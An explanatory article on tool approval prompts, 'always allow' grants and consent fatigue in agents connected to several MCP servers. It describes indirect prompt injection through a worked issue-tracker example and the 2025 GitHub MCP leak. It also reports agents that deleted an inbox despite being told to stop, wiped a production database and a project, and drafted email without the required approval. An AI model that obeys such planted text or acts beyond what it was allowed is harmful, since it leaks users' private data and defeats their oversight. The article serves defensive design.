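# Approval prompts, "always allow" settings and consent fatigue in AI agents connected to several tool servers

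## What is a tool approval prompt, and why do agents with several servers need one?

A tool approval prompt is a dialog that holds an AI agent's action until the user allows or refuses it. The agent is a language model running inside an application, and it acts through tools, which are named operations such as reading a file, posting a comment or sending an email. The application, such as Claude Desktop, Cursor or VS Code, is called the client, and the programs that offer it tools are called servers. Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a client find and call tools on separate servers, so one agent can work with a person's mail, documents and issue tracker in the same session. A tool call is a single request to run a named tool with particular arguments. Read tools bring data in, while write tools change, send or publish something.

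Programmers were early users of such agents, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes consumer agents that now act across people's email, files, payments and personal data.

Telling the model to ask first is a much weaker safeguard than an approval prompt, because the model may not follow the instruction. An approval prompt is part of the client's own code, which holds the call until the user answers. Yan recounts the case of a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and ignored an order to stop. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) lists further accidents, including one in which a coding agent in Cursor deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call. The agent's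 standing instructions prohibited destructive operations, but no confirmation dialog blocked the call.

Those agents went wrong without anyone attacking them. Agents that read other people's text run a further risk because of the way they work.

### The agent loop

The sequence below follows the message flow in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the section on tool calls in the current specification (revised 28 July 2026). The client adds the approval step to this flow.

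1. The client fetches a list of tools from each connected server, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each, and passes these to the model along with the user's request.
2. The model selects a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The client checks whether the call may run. It lets the call through, blocks it, or shows the user an approval prompt.
4. If the call may run, the client sends it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the output.
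5. The client adds the output to the model's context, meaning all the text the model works from, and the model either selects another tool or writes its answer.

The model never contacts a server itself. Every call passes through the client, which is why a dialog at step 3 can stop one.

A small request can take many turns of this loop. In an example from VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents*, an agent fixing a failing test searches for the test, reads the related code, edits a file, runs the test in the terminal and uses the result to decide whether to repeat the loop. A client that asked for approval of every call would show the user at least four dialogs for one bug. The same page distinguishes enabling a tool from approving it. The agent may choose an enabled tool, but a permission check still follows.

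### One context for every server

MCP keeps servers apart from one another. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server receives only the information it needs, cannot read the whole conversation and cannot see into other servers. (In the specification's own vocabulary the application is the "host", and a "client" is a connector inside it, one for each server. Ordinary usage, in which the client is the whole application, is simpler.)

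This isolation does not extend to the model. The application keeps the full history and combines the outputs of all the servers, since an agent that could not see mail and documents together would be of little use. Text from a public issue tracker therefore ends up in the same context as a private document and the user's request, and it can influence a call to any server. A stranger who posts to the tracker may get the agent to use the document server, even though the tracker's operator learns nothing about that server.

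In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The paper attributes this weakness to how language models work. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between the two. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

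*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 frontier models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and the participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack, such as seeing the conversation up to the point of attack, so the figures are better read as an upper bound for those models than as a forecast. Even a low success rate is a concern when anyone can post to the source the agent reads, because attackers can try many times. If attempts were independent, which they are not quite, a hundred of them at 0.5% each would produce at least one success about 39% of the time.

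In nearly all of the competition's scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of the attack. A user who checks only that reply would have missed these attacks. An approval prompt appears before the action, when the user can still prevent it by refusing.

Connecting more servers adds risk because their tools can be dangerous in combination. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. In a March post on tool descriptions, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) points out that users routinely assemble all three by combining servers that may each be harmless alone. The risk of a tool that searches email therefore depends on what else the session contains.

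One strict safeguard is to cut an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, an idea David C quotes approvingly from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that had read a stranger's post would then lose access to the private documents. This would be effective, but it would also prevent much of what people connect several servers to do. With an approval prompt, which is less strict, the agent keeps its tools and a person decides which calls to allow.

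### An example with six tools

Suppose a user has connected three servers. An issue tracker, to which anyone can post, offers `issues.read` and `issues.comment`. A private document server offers `docs.search`, `docs.read` and `docs.write`. A mail server offers `mail.send`. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The specification recommends that clients tell such tools apart, for instance with prefixes like those used here.

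The user asks for a summary of the open issues. The model selects `issues.read`, the client shows a prompt, and the user allows the call because the task needs it. The tracker returns twelve issues, all describing bugs. The last one also contains a paragraph written for the agent rather than the developers, with instructions to find the plan for the next product in the documents and post it as a comment on the issue.

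If the model follows that paragraph, its next call is `docs.search`. The prompt for this call looks harmless, because searching one's own documents changes nothing and an agent might reasonably need background on a bug. The user allows it, then allows `docs.read` for the same reason. The private plan is now in the model's context, next to the stranger's paragraph, but none of it has reached the tracker or the public.

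The fourth call is `issues.comment`, with an issue number and the text of the plan as its arguments. The client shows the first write prompt of the run. If the user allows the call, everyone who can read the tracker can read the plan. Refusing would not interfere with the summary, which does not require a comment. An attentive user could spot the problem from the tool's name and the text about to be sent, but would have to work out alone that the idea for the comment came from the twelfth issue.

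### Who has to ask

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the host application responsible for obtaining the user's consent. The specification's overview states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but also that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The messages exchanged with a server include no proof that a person agreed to a call.

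The duty to get consent is also weaker than it sounds. In the specification, words such as MUST and SHOULD have formal force only in capitals, and the "must" in the sentence about consent is in lower case. The page on tools does use capitals, but it says only that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. SHOULD marks a recommendation, which a developer may set aside for good reason.

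The passages also differ on which calls need a prompt. The overview covers any tool. The page on tools recommends confirmation prompts "for operations" in one place and "on sensitive operations" in another, and adds that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". The text can therefore be read to support a client that asks about every call or one that asks only about calls classed as sensitive. One recommendation that bears directly on the example is that clients should show the user a tool's inputs before the call, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks. It does not cover where those inputs came from.

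Li and colleagues add that the protocol has no mechanism for limiting consent to particular arguments or for revoking a permission the user has given. Developers design any such controls for their own clients, so the controls differ from client to client.

Smith (2026), in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks*, reports that new MCP capabilities from Anthropic let tool builders require human approval before risky actions. Builders know what their tools can do, which is a good reason to let them require approval. But the builder of `issues.comment` can't see the private document that the agent read a moment earlier, so the client is still the only place where anyone could judge the whole run.

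### How a server describes its tools

A client that asks for approval of only some calls needs to know what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. *mcp_types*, the reference for the protocol's official Python toolkit, defines them as follows.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server leaves it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
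| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, and not only additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The second and third hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. A client that applies the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that writes, may destroy data and interacts with external systems. The Model Context Protocol project concedes that many servers ship without hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Clients that apply them strictly show extra approval prompts for harmless tools that lack hints.

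A server's author can also deliberately mislabel a tool, for example by marking it read-only when it deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it cannot trust, and another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. Under the specification, clients MUST treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each client decides which servers to trust. According to the project's post, most clients in practice trust any server the user has installed, which is a low bar because the user may have installed it only minutes earlier.

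Even accurate hints have limits, as the six tools show. `issues.read` is correctly marked read-only, but it brings in the planted instructions. `issues.comment` and `mail.send` write, but they only add something, so accurate hints would mark both as non-destructive. A client that prompted only for destructive tools would ask about `docs.write`, which can overwrite a file, but would let the agent post the private plan as a comment without asking. Prompting for every tool that is not read-only would catch the comment. The `openWorldHint` comes closest to describing the actual danger, since it marks tools that reach outside parties, but it too describes one tool at a time. According to the same post, no client displayed any of these hints in its approval prompts as of March 2026.

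### When users stop answering one call at a time

Answering the same prompt repeatedly is tedious, so clients offer to save the user's answer. A grant is a saved approval that lets later calls run without a prompt, and its scope is what it covers and for how long. A blanket grant, often labelled "always allow", covers every future call to a tool, to a server or to all tools.

Habituation means paying less attention to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. Consent fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reviewing them after receiving many. It can come from habituation, the effort of each decision or time pressure. Li and colleagues describe how users then click "Allow" by reflex or grant blanket permissions that are broader than they intended.

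The second result is that the dialog no longer appears. If the user in the example had chosen "always allow" for `issues.comment` a week earlier, while the agent was answering a genuine bug report, the agent would have sent the plan out without a write prompt.

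## What do Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code ask, and what can users allow permanently?

Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code all combine two kinds of setting, modes and grants. A mode applies to the whole session and determines who reviews the agent's calls: the user, an automated reviewer (a model that judges each call in the user's place) or nobody. Grants cover particular tools, servers, commands or websites. Whether an old "always allow" grant suppresses the prompt before a write action therefore depends on the client and the mode as well as the grant. Anthropic and Cursor both changed their default or recommended mode during 2026, so people who learned these settings in the spring may now see far fewer prompts without having granted anything new.

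### Claude Desktop

Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls a connected server a "connector". Its apps used to separate ordinary chat from Cowork, an agent for longer tasks involving files and connected services. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it began merging the two on 16 September 2026. In the merged version, one permission setting in the message box, either Manual or Auto, covers both.

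In Manual mode, Claude pauses before an action and the user chooses Allow or Deny. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists these choices but does not specify how much of a call's arguments the dialog displays. The Cowork dialog also has an "Allow for all tasks" option, which saves blanket permission for the tool, labeled "Always allow" in the settings menu. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* uses a third label, "Allow always", and advises users to click it only if they trust the server and tool to run unsupervised.

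In Auto mode, an automated check looks for problems such as data theft or prompt injection before most actions run. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about each step. People who still have the separate Cowork interface can also choose a third mode, Skip, which removes the automated check and most of the prompts.

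Each connector tool also has its own permission. The existing choices are "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", and Anthropic is gradually adding a fourth, "Always ask". The permission and the mode together determine what happens when the tool is called.

| Tool permission | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always allow | Runs | Runs with no prompt and no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
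| Needs approval | Prompts the user | Runs unless the automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Prompts the user | Prompts the user | Prompts the user |
| Blocked | Denied | Denied | Denied |

"Needs approval" is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the mode. In Manual mode, Claude asks the user before running the tool. In Auto mode, Anthropic defines the setting as "Runs without asking you, unless an automated check flags the action as risky," so the user may never see the call. "Always allow" removes the automated check too, but if the connector marks a tool as destructive, Claude still runs the check or asks the user first.

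The exception for destructive tools would not help in the issue tracker example, because `issues.comment` counts as non-destructive. If the user had set the tool to "Always allow" and was working in Auto mode, Claude would post the private plan without a prompt or a check. If the user had left it at "Needs approval", the automated check would at least have reviewed the comment.

Auto mode became the default in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for Claude Code, its programming agent, from 14 August on Pro, Max and Team plans. A 22 October update to the post extended it to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. Anthropic's guide to Cowork describes the change as still rolling out and also lists the Ultra plan. Enterprise accounts start in Manual mode, except in Chrome's side panel. Anyone who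 last chose Manual in a particular browser or app keeps it there.

"Always ask" is for people who want to approve a particular tool themselves, such as one that sends email. The dialog then offers "Allow once" or a refusal, and the user's answer replaces the automated check for that call. The setting has some gaps:

- It covers a single tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.
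- Choosing "Always allow" later for the tool or its group cancels it, even if the user does so on a phone.
- A scheduled task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool.
- Claude's research feature does not fully support it. Research can call connector tools without further approval, and Anthropic advises turning off write tools before using it.

In Claude Cowork, members of an organisation can permanently allow write tools only after an administrator enables the option, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Until then, Cowork greys out "Allow for all tasks", ignores "Always allow" preferences that members saved earlier, and requires them to approve write tools in each task. Read-only tools are exempt only if the connector labels them as read-only. Most custom connectors don't label their tools, so members have to approve those connectors' read-only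 tools too.

To review a grant, the user opens Customize, then Connectors, selects the connector and looks at its Permissions tab, where each tool has its own row. Disconnecting the connector withdraws Claude's access to the whole service. For websites, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an "Always allow actions on this site" option. The user can review and revoke these grants in the browser extension's settings, which also show past permissions. Even with such a grant, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

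Claude Code treats broad permissions differently from the Claude apps. In auto mode, it temporarily suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the automated check. Narrower rules still apply before the check. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a rule telling Claude Code to ask about a particular action still produces a prompt in auto mode.

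### Cursor

Cursor's *Run Modes* lists three modes for agents that run on the user's own computer. In Allowlist mode, calls on a saved list run without a prompt and other MCP calls need the user's approval. In Run Everything mode, every call runs. In Auto-review mode, calls on the saved list run, and other shell commands (text commands to the operating system) run where possible in a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses they can reach. A model that Cursor calls the classifier reviews everything else, including all MCP calls that aren't on the list, because the sandbox only handles shell commands.

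The classifier is a small model on Cursor's servers, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Claude 4.5 Haiku as a substitute. To judge a call, it can read files on the user's machine, for instance a script that a command is about to run. If it blocks a call, the agent can try another approach. Users see an approval prompt mainly when the agent still considers the blocked action sensible.

Cursor deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode in version 3.5 on 22 May 2026. New users can't select it, but Allowlist mode with an empty list has the same effect. On 29 May, version 3.6 introduced Auto-review as the recommended default. Cursor's *Agent Security* still describes a default in which the user approves each server connection and then each tool call, but according to a Cursor help page, the default changed with version 3.6. The dated changelog is the better guide to new installations.

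In the forum thread *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*, a user asked for approvals limited to one session or one project. A reply on Cursor's behalf said the editor's prompt only let users run the call once, add it to the global allowlist, or skip it. In a later version, 3.12, a user reported the buttons as "Run", "Always Run" and "Skip". Users could therefore allow one call or all future calls to the tool, but could not limit approval to a session or project.

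That report comes from *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, a thread about a more serious problem. According to Cursor's documentation, an arrow beside the tool's name would reveal the arguments, but the user found neither in Allowlist mode or Auto-review. In *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, a reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed that a display change had removed the arguments from the approval prompt. In the tracker example, a user affected by this fault would have seen that the agent was trying to post a comment, but not that it contained the private plan. These reports concern particular releases, and Cursor may have restored the arguments since.

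Saved grants can be much broader than a single tool. Cursor's *permissions.json reference* describes entries in the form `server:tool`, with an asterisk as a wildcard:

- `linear:list_issues` allows one tool on one server.
- `github:*` allows every tool on one server.
- `*:search` would allow a tool named `search` on any server.
- `*:*` allows every tool on every server.

The entries have no field for an expiry date, so they last until someone removes them. Users can edit them in Cursor's settings or in a file named `permissions.json`, which Cursor rereads whenever it changes. A project can have its own `permissions.json`, which Cursor combines with the user's personal one. Teams can share a project's file, so a person may work under rules that a colleague wrote. If either file defines a list of MCP tools, that list replaces the one in the settings screen, and Cursor hides the button for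 adding entries there. A team administrator's list overrides those in the files and the settings screen.

People can also write instructions for the classifier in plain English, such as a request to see every deletion first. Cursor says these instructions guide the classifier but are not enforced. It also calls the allowlist a best-effort convenience with no security guarantee.

In an older report, *Hierarchy of auto-run permissions is unclear*, a user of Cursor 1.6, built in September 2025, had selected "Ask Every Time" and then added one tool to the allowlist from its approval prompt. Cursor stopped asking about that tool, and the user could find no record of the grant. According to Cursor's current reference, however, versions before 3.5 ignored the allowlist in that mode. Either the behaviour changed between those versions or the user had found a bug.

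### VS Code

In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the available permissions depend on the harness, the program that runs the agent loop inside the editor. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* covers the Copilot, Local, Claude and Codex harnesses. Microsoft has deprecated Local and plans to remove it in February 2027.

Copilot sessions have three permission levels. Manual, the default unless an organisation chooses another, follows the user's saved approvals and asks about everything else. Under Assisted, a language model assesses each call, and VS Code asks the user about any call the model does not approve. Allow all runs every call without asking. The first time a user selects Assisted or Allow all, VS Code shows a warning that the user must confirm. Users can switch levels at any time from a menu beside the chat box, and the choice applies only to the current session.

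When VS Code needs approval for a tool, its dialog shows the tool's name and input parameters. The user can approve a single use or choose a broader grant, with options that vary by tool and harness. Copilot sessions offer fairly narrow grants for common actions:

| Action | What the grant can cover |
| --- | --- |
| Terminal command | The exact command, or a suggested opening such as `npm run build` with any further arguments |
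| Web fetch | The displayed host only, so a grant for `example.com` does not cover its subdomains |
| Reading or editing a file | One file or, where VS Code offers it, a folder, with separate grants for reading and editing |

"Allow Once" is the default for these actions. The user can instead allow the action for the current session or choose "Always Allow", which remains in effect after a restart. Cursor has no session option, so its users choose between allowing one call and allowing all future calls.

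For MCP tools, the VS Code command "Chat: Manage Tool Approval" opens a list of tools grouped by source, such as a server or an extension. Each tool has two approvals. The first lets the tool run without a confirmation dialog. The second lets VS Code add the tool's result to the model's context without review. Microsoft advises caution with the second approval when the result includes external data, which may contain prompt injection. The user can trust every tool from a server at once by ticking the boxes at the top of its group.

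Approval of results happens after a tool has run but before the model reads the output. In the tracker example, the dialog before `issues.read` can't show the planted paragraph, because the client hasn't fetched the issues yet. A review of the results could show it, but the user would still have to read all twelve issues closely enough to notice it. Anthropic's and Cursor's guides to their permission settings don't describe a step where the user reviews results.

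Local sessions apply the same division to web pages. The first approval lets the agent contact an address and protects against sending data to an untrusted site. The second lets the page's content into the context. Adding a site to the editor's list of trusted domains removes only the first prompt. In Copilot sessions, "Always Allow" for a web fetch likewise saves approval only for the request, not the response.

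VS Code users can mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval. The tool's dialog then has no option to save an approval for later calls. Microsoft says a tool marked this way always requires manual approval, but it also says Allow all runs every tool call without confirmation, and its guide doesn't specify which setting takes precedence.

Users can revoke individual grants in the same list. "Chat: Reset Tool Confirmations" clears all saved approvals at once. Sessions on a remote machine keep their own approvals, and VS Code does not send them the user's local settings. A separate global setting approves all tools in every workspace and, unlike Allow all, is not limited to one session.

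Many of these settings depend on the type of session. Assisted is available only in Copilot sessions. Sessions that work in a worktree, a separate copy of the project, always use Allow all. Claude sessions replace the three levels with "Edit automatically", "Request approval" and "Plan", while Codex sessions offer "Default Permissions", "Auto-Review" and "Full Access". Anthropic also has its own VS Code extension for Claude Code, and recent versions of it start in auto mode. Two people using Claude in VS Code may therefore have different prompts and defaults.

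### The three clients compared

The following table gives the position in November 2026 for agents connected to MCP servers. The VS Code column describes Copilot sessions.

| | Claude Desktop | Cursor | VS Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modes | Manual and Auto; also Skip in the separate Cowork interface | Auto-review, Allowlist, Run Everything | Manual, Assisted, Allow all |
| Default | Auto on most paid plans, still rolling out; Manual on Enterprise | Auto-review recommended | Manual, unless the organisation sets another |
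| What the prompt displays | The requested action; Anthropic's guide does not specify the detail | The tool's name, with arguments behind an arrow; some 2026 releases omitted the arguments | The tool's name and input parameters |
| Answers for one call | Allow or Deny | Run or Skip | Approve a single use or decline |
| Permanent grant from the prompt | "Allow for all tasks" | "Always Run" | Depends on the tool |
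| Broadest saved grant | A group of tools within a connector | Every tool on every server | Every tool in every workspace |
| Duration | Until the user changes it | Until someone removes the entry | The current session, or until the user removes it |
| When the automated reviewer objects | Claude tries another way or asks | The agent tries another way or requests a prompt | The user gets a prompt |
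| Where to review and revoke | The connector's Permissions tab | The settings screen or `permissions.json` | Manage Tool Approval, or Reset Tool Confirmations for everything |

Agents that run remotely may follow different rules. Cursor's Cloud Agents run on their own remote machines and never ask the user to approve an action. Anthropic now runs Cowork tasks on its own servers for most users. Those sessions can't use the local tool servers configured in Claude Desktop, but they can still reach connectors over the internet.

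### A test of five commercial agents

Documentation describes how a company intends its permissions to work. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested how those permissions worked in practice in late May and early June 2026. They covered the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but not Cursor or VS Code.

The researchers set up a new account for each agent in a clean environment. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a local folder. They requested tasks under each available setting, starting a new session each time, then revoked the access and tried again. They tested only a few tasks, and the products are closed, change often and may not behave the same way twice, so later releases may differ.

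The Claude chatbot had three permission settings at the time: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for that action. A field in the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

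They concluded that an automated reviewer had silently approved the call. That is plausible, but they could not inspect Claude's internal software. Claude's explanation that it had inferred permission from their request is weak evidence, because a model's account of its behaviour may be wrong. The log is much stronger evidence that the client did not require a prompt. Creating a draft is fairly low-risk, since nothing leaves the mailbox, but removing access to the tool was the only sure way to prevent such calls.

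Anthropic has changed its settings and guide since the walkthrough. The guide now states that a "Needs approval" tool can run without a prompt in Auto mode, and users can choose "Always ask" to request one every time. The walkthrough therefore can't show whether Manual mode now prompts for every call to a "Needs approval" tool, as the guide describes.

Michael and Roesner found no way within Cowork to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but older sessions in the history still had it when the researchers reopened them, although a warning in the app suggested otherwise. As far as they could determine, users could revoke access permanently only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app. Anthropic's current guide describes how to delete a task from the history,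 but does not present this as a way to revoke access to a folder.

In ChatGPT's chat mode, the user had to approve every action that a permission covered and could not approve actions in advance or turn the prompts off. Agent mode, in which the model controls a remote browser, gave the researchers no way to approve or deny its actions in that browser. Without asking, it did things that required permission in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. Codex was easier to understand because its automated reviewer had a visible switch and was off by default. But the switch applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not review one tool's actions personally and leave the rest to the automated reviewer.

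Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for agent permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Most of the commercial agents did allow this, despite the problem with Cowork's folders.

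## What does "always allow" authorise when several servers are connected?

Users usually answer an approval prompt with the current task in mind, but "always allow" applies beyond that task. For tools on MCP servers, the grant typically records only which tool may run, not why the user agreed, what data the agent was handling or where the data was going. A user who permanently allows `issues.comment` while the agent is answering a bug report also lets the agent post any text, from any connected server, on any issue the account can reach.

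### A grant covers a tool and all its arguments

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an invented office task. An agent replying to a product enquiry requests a file search to find pricing data. The user, tired of prompts, permanently allows the search tool. Later the agent searches the whole home directory, compresses a sensitive file, and sends it with an email tool that the user has also allowed. The client doesn't prompt the user because both searches are calls to the same tool, and it can't distinguish between them.

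Limiting a grant to one project helps less than it seems to. Li and colleagues point out that a project setting controls when the grant applies, but the tool can still reach files outside the project.

Claude Code offers narrower rules for its built-in tools than for tools on MCP servers. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, users can limit web fetches to one domain and shell commands to those that begin with certain words. An allow rule for MCP can name a tool, a group of similarly named tools on one server, or the whole server. Claude Code skips an MCP allow rule in a settings file if the rule includes an argument.

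The guide also says that allow rules generally don't match single arguments because one acceptable value does not make the whole call safe. This is fair, since a rule that allowed comments only on the twelfth issue would still let the agent paste the private plan there. Claude Code does at least ignore an allow rule that covers every MCP server at once, while Cursor accepts one.

The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can also set a whole category of a connector's tools, such as all its read-only tools, to "Always allow", according to Anthropic's guide to connectors.

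### Grants outlast the task

The user's reason for allowing a tool often ends with the task, but a permanent grant stays in force. Permanent grants do save users from repeated prompts. GitLab's plan for its Duo agent, *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, describes a version in which approvals expired at the end of each session. People with recurring work, such as developers who always approve `git` commands, had to approve the same things again in every session, so GitLab planned to save approvals to disk.

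In *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, Cursor user Dhaval_Shewale asked for an approval that would expire when the chat ends. Users would not have to click "Run" dozens of times in one conversation, but they would still review access to databases and outside services at the start of the next one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had changed a protection setting rather than chosen "always allow" for a tool, but "always allow" creates the same risk because the permission can remain after its purpose has gone.

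An existing grant can also become more dangerous when the user connects another server. Suppose the user connects only the issue tracker and permanently allows `issues.read` and `issues.comment`. The agent can copy public text back to a public tracker, which is fairly harmless. A month later, the user connects the document server and permanently allows `docs.read`. The old grant for comments now lets the agent publish private documents, but the user hasn't reconsidered that grant and nothing triggers another approval prompt for it.

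### How grants combine

One way to measure this effect is to count paths, which are pairs of tools where one can read data into the agent's context and the other can write it out. If the user has permanently allowed both tools, and the client is in a mode where those permissions apply, it shows no prompt for either.

The example has three read tools and three write tools. Six separate grants therefore open 3 × 3 = 9 paths.

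| | `issues.comment` | `docs.write` | `mail.send` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `issues.read` | Public text returns to the tracker | A stranger's text enters private documents | A stranger's text goes out by email |
| `docs.search` | Private search results become public | Search results stay on the document server | Private search results go out by email |
| `docs.read` | A private document becomes public | The text stays on the document server | A private document goes out by email |

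Four of the nine paths carry private documents to email or public comments. Two more carry text from the public tracker into the user's documents or outgoing mail, and the other three stay within one server. The user decided on each of six tools separately and never saw a prompt about any of the paths.

The same calculation works for *n* servers, each with *r* read tools and *w* write tools. The user needs *n*(*r* + *w*) grants to allow every tool. There are *nr* read tools and *nw* write tools, which gives *n*²*rw* paths. Each server has *rw* paths of its own, so *nrw* paths stay within a server and the remaining *n*(*n* − 1)*rw* cross from one server to another.

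With four read tools and two write tools on each server, the numbers are as follows.

| Servers | Grants | Paths | Paths between servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 32 | 16 |
| 3 | 18 | 72 | 48 |
| 5 | 30 | 200 | 160 |
| 10 | 60 | 800 | 720 |

The number of grants grows in proportion to the number of servers, while the number of paths grows with the square of the number of servers. A user with five servers who adds a sixth of the same kind gives six more grants and opens 88 more paths. Server-wide grants reduce the number of clicks but not the number of paths. With five servers, five such grants would open all 200 paths, as would a single wildcard entry in Cursor.

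A path causes harm only if the agent misuses it, either by mistake or because planted instructions have misled it. Many of these paths are useful, and people connect servers to get them. For example, someone who wants a summary of the open issues sent to a colleague needs the path from `issues.read` to `mail.send`.

The count also gives every path equal weight, although publishing a private plan is much worse than copying one document into another. In other ways the count is too low, since it covers only pairs of tools, whereas the attack in the example combines several. Some tools also belong on both sides. A web search brings in results, but it also sends the search terms, which could contain private text, to an outside company. The count is useful for comparing two sets of grants, but not for estimating the chance of a leak.

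### Allowing reads and asking about writes

A common compromise is to allow read tools permanently and keep the prompts for write tools. *Wiring up connectors*, a lesson in TechWolf's course on working with Claude, teaches this arrangement. The lesson has reads run in the background and writes always need approval, so that people can use Cowork for real work without worrying about having to clean up afterwards. By default, Anthropic similarly requires members of organisations that use Cowork to approve write tools in each task.

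The compromise has two advantages. If the user grants no write tools, none of the 200 paths in the five-server example can run from end to end without a prompt. The user also sees far fewer prompts, since a task with fifteen reads and one write produces one dialog instead of sixteen.

But the write prompt is then the only human check on everything the agent has read. In the tracker example, a user who approved every call would at least have seen the agent search the private documents and open one. With reads always allowed, the first dialog the user sees is for `issues.comment`, after the agent has read the stranger's paragraph and the plan. With five servers, the text in that dialog could have come from any of twenty read tools, or from several of them at once.

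Immediately after recommending this setup, TechWolf encourages people to combine connectors, such as a calendar, email and Slack, because one connector alone is of limited use. This is good advice for getting work done, but it also increases the number of sources the user has to consider when a write prompt appears.

VS Code's separate approval for tool results would add a check earlier in the run. But a user who has allowed reads to run without prompts will probably not want to review each result.

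Users can also easily weaken this compromise. Someone who asks an agent to comment on forty issues will face forty prompts, and permanently allowing `issues.comment` is an obvious way to avoid them. In the six-tool example, this reopens three paths, two of which carry private documents to the public tracker. In the five-server example, one write grant reopens twenty paths, because it can receive data from all twenty read tools. Withdrawing one write grant there closes twenty paths, whereas withdrawing one read grant closes only ten.

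A stricter version blocks write tools altogether. Anthropic suggests that an organisation might let Claude search and summarise email but not send it. This blocks any sequence of tool calls that would end in sending an email, but people then have to send the messages themselves.

The compromise also depends on classifying tools correctly. If web searches or fetches are classed as reads and the user permanently allows them, the agent can send private text out in a request without triggering the approval prompt for writes.

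### The GitHub case of May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this kind of leak with real products. Invariant, a security company, connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, using an account with a public repository and several private ones that held personal projects and information. Anyone could open an issue on the public repository, so the researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent.

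The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked data included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. This was a demonstration with prepared repositories, and Invariant reported no theft from a real user.

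Claude Desktop asked users to confirm individual tool calls by default, so a careful user could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs wrote, without giving a figure, that many users already chose "Always Allow" and stopped monitoring what the agent did. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* described this more cautiously, as something the researchers suspected.

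The whole attack took place on one server. Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server alone supplied all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". In the path count, this leak would count as a path within a server, the kind that looks safer. The boundary that mattered was between a public and a private repository, and a grant that names only a tool covers both.

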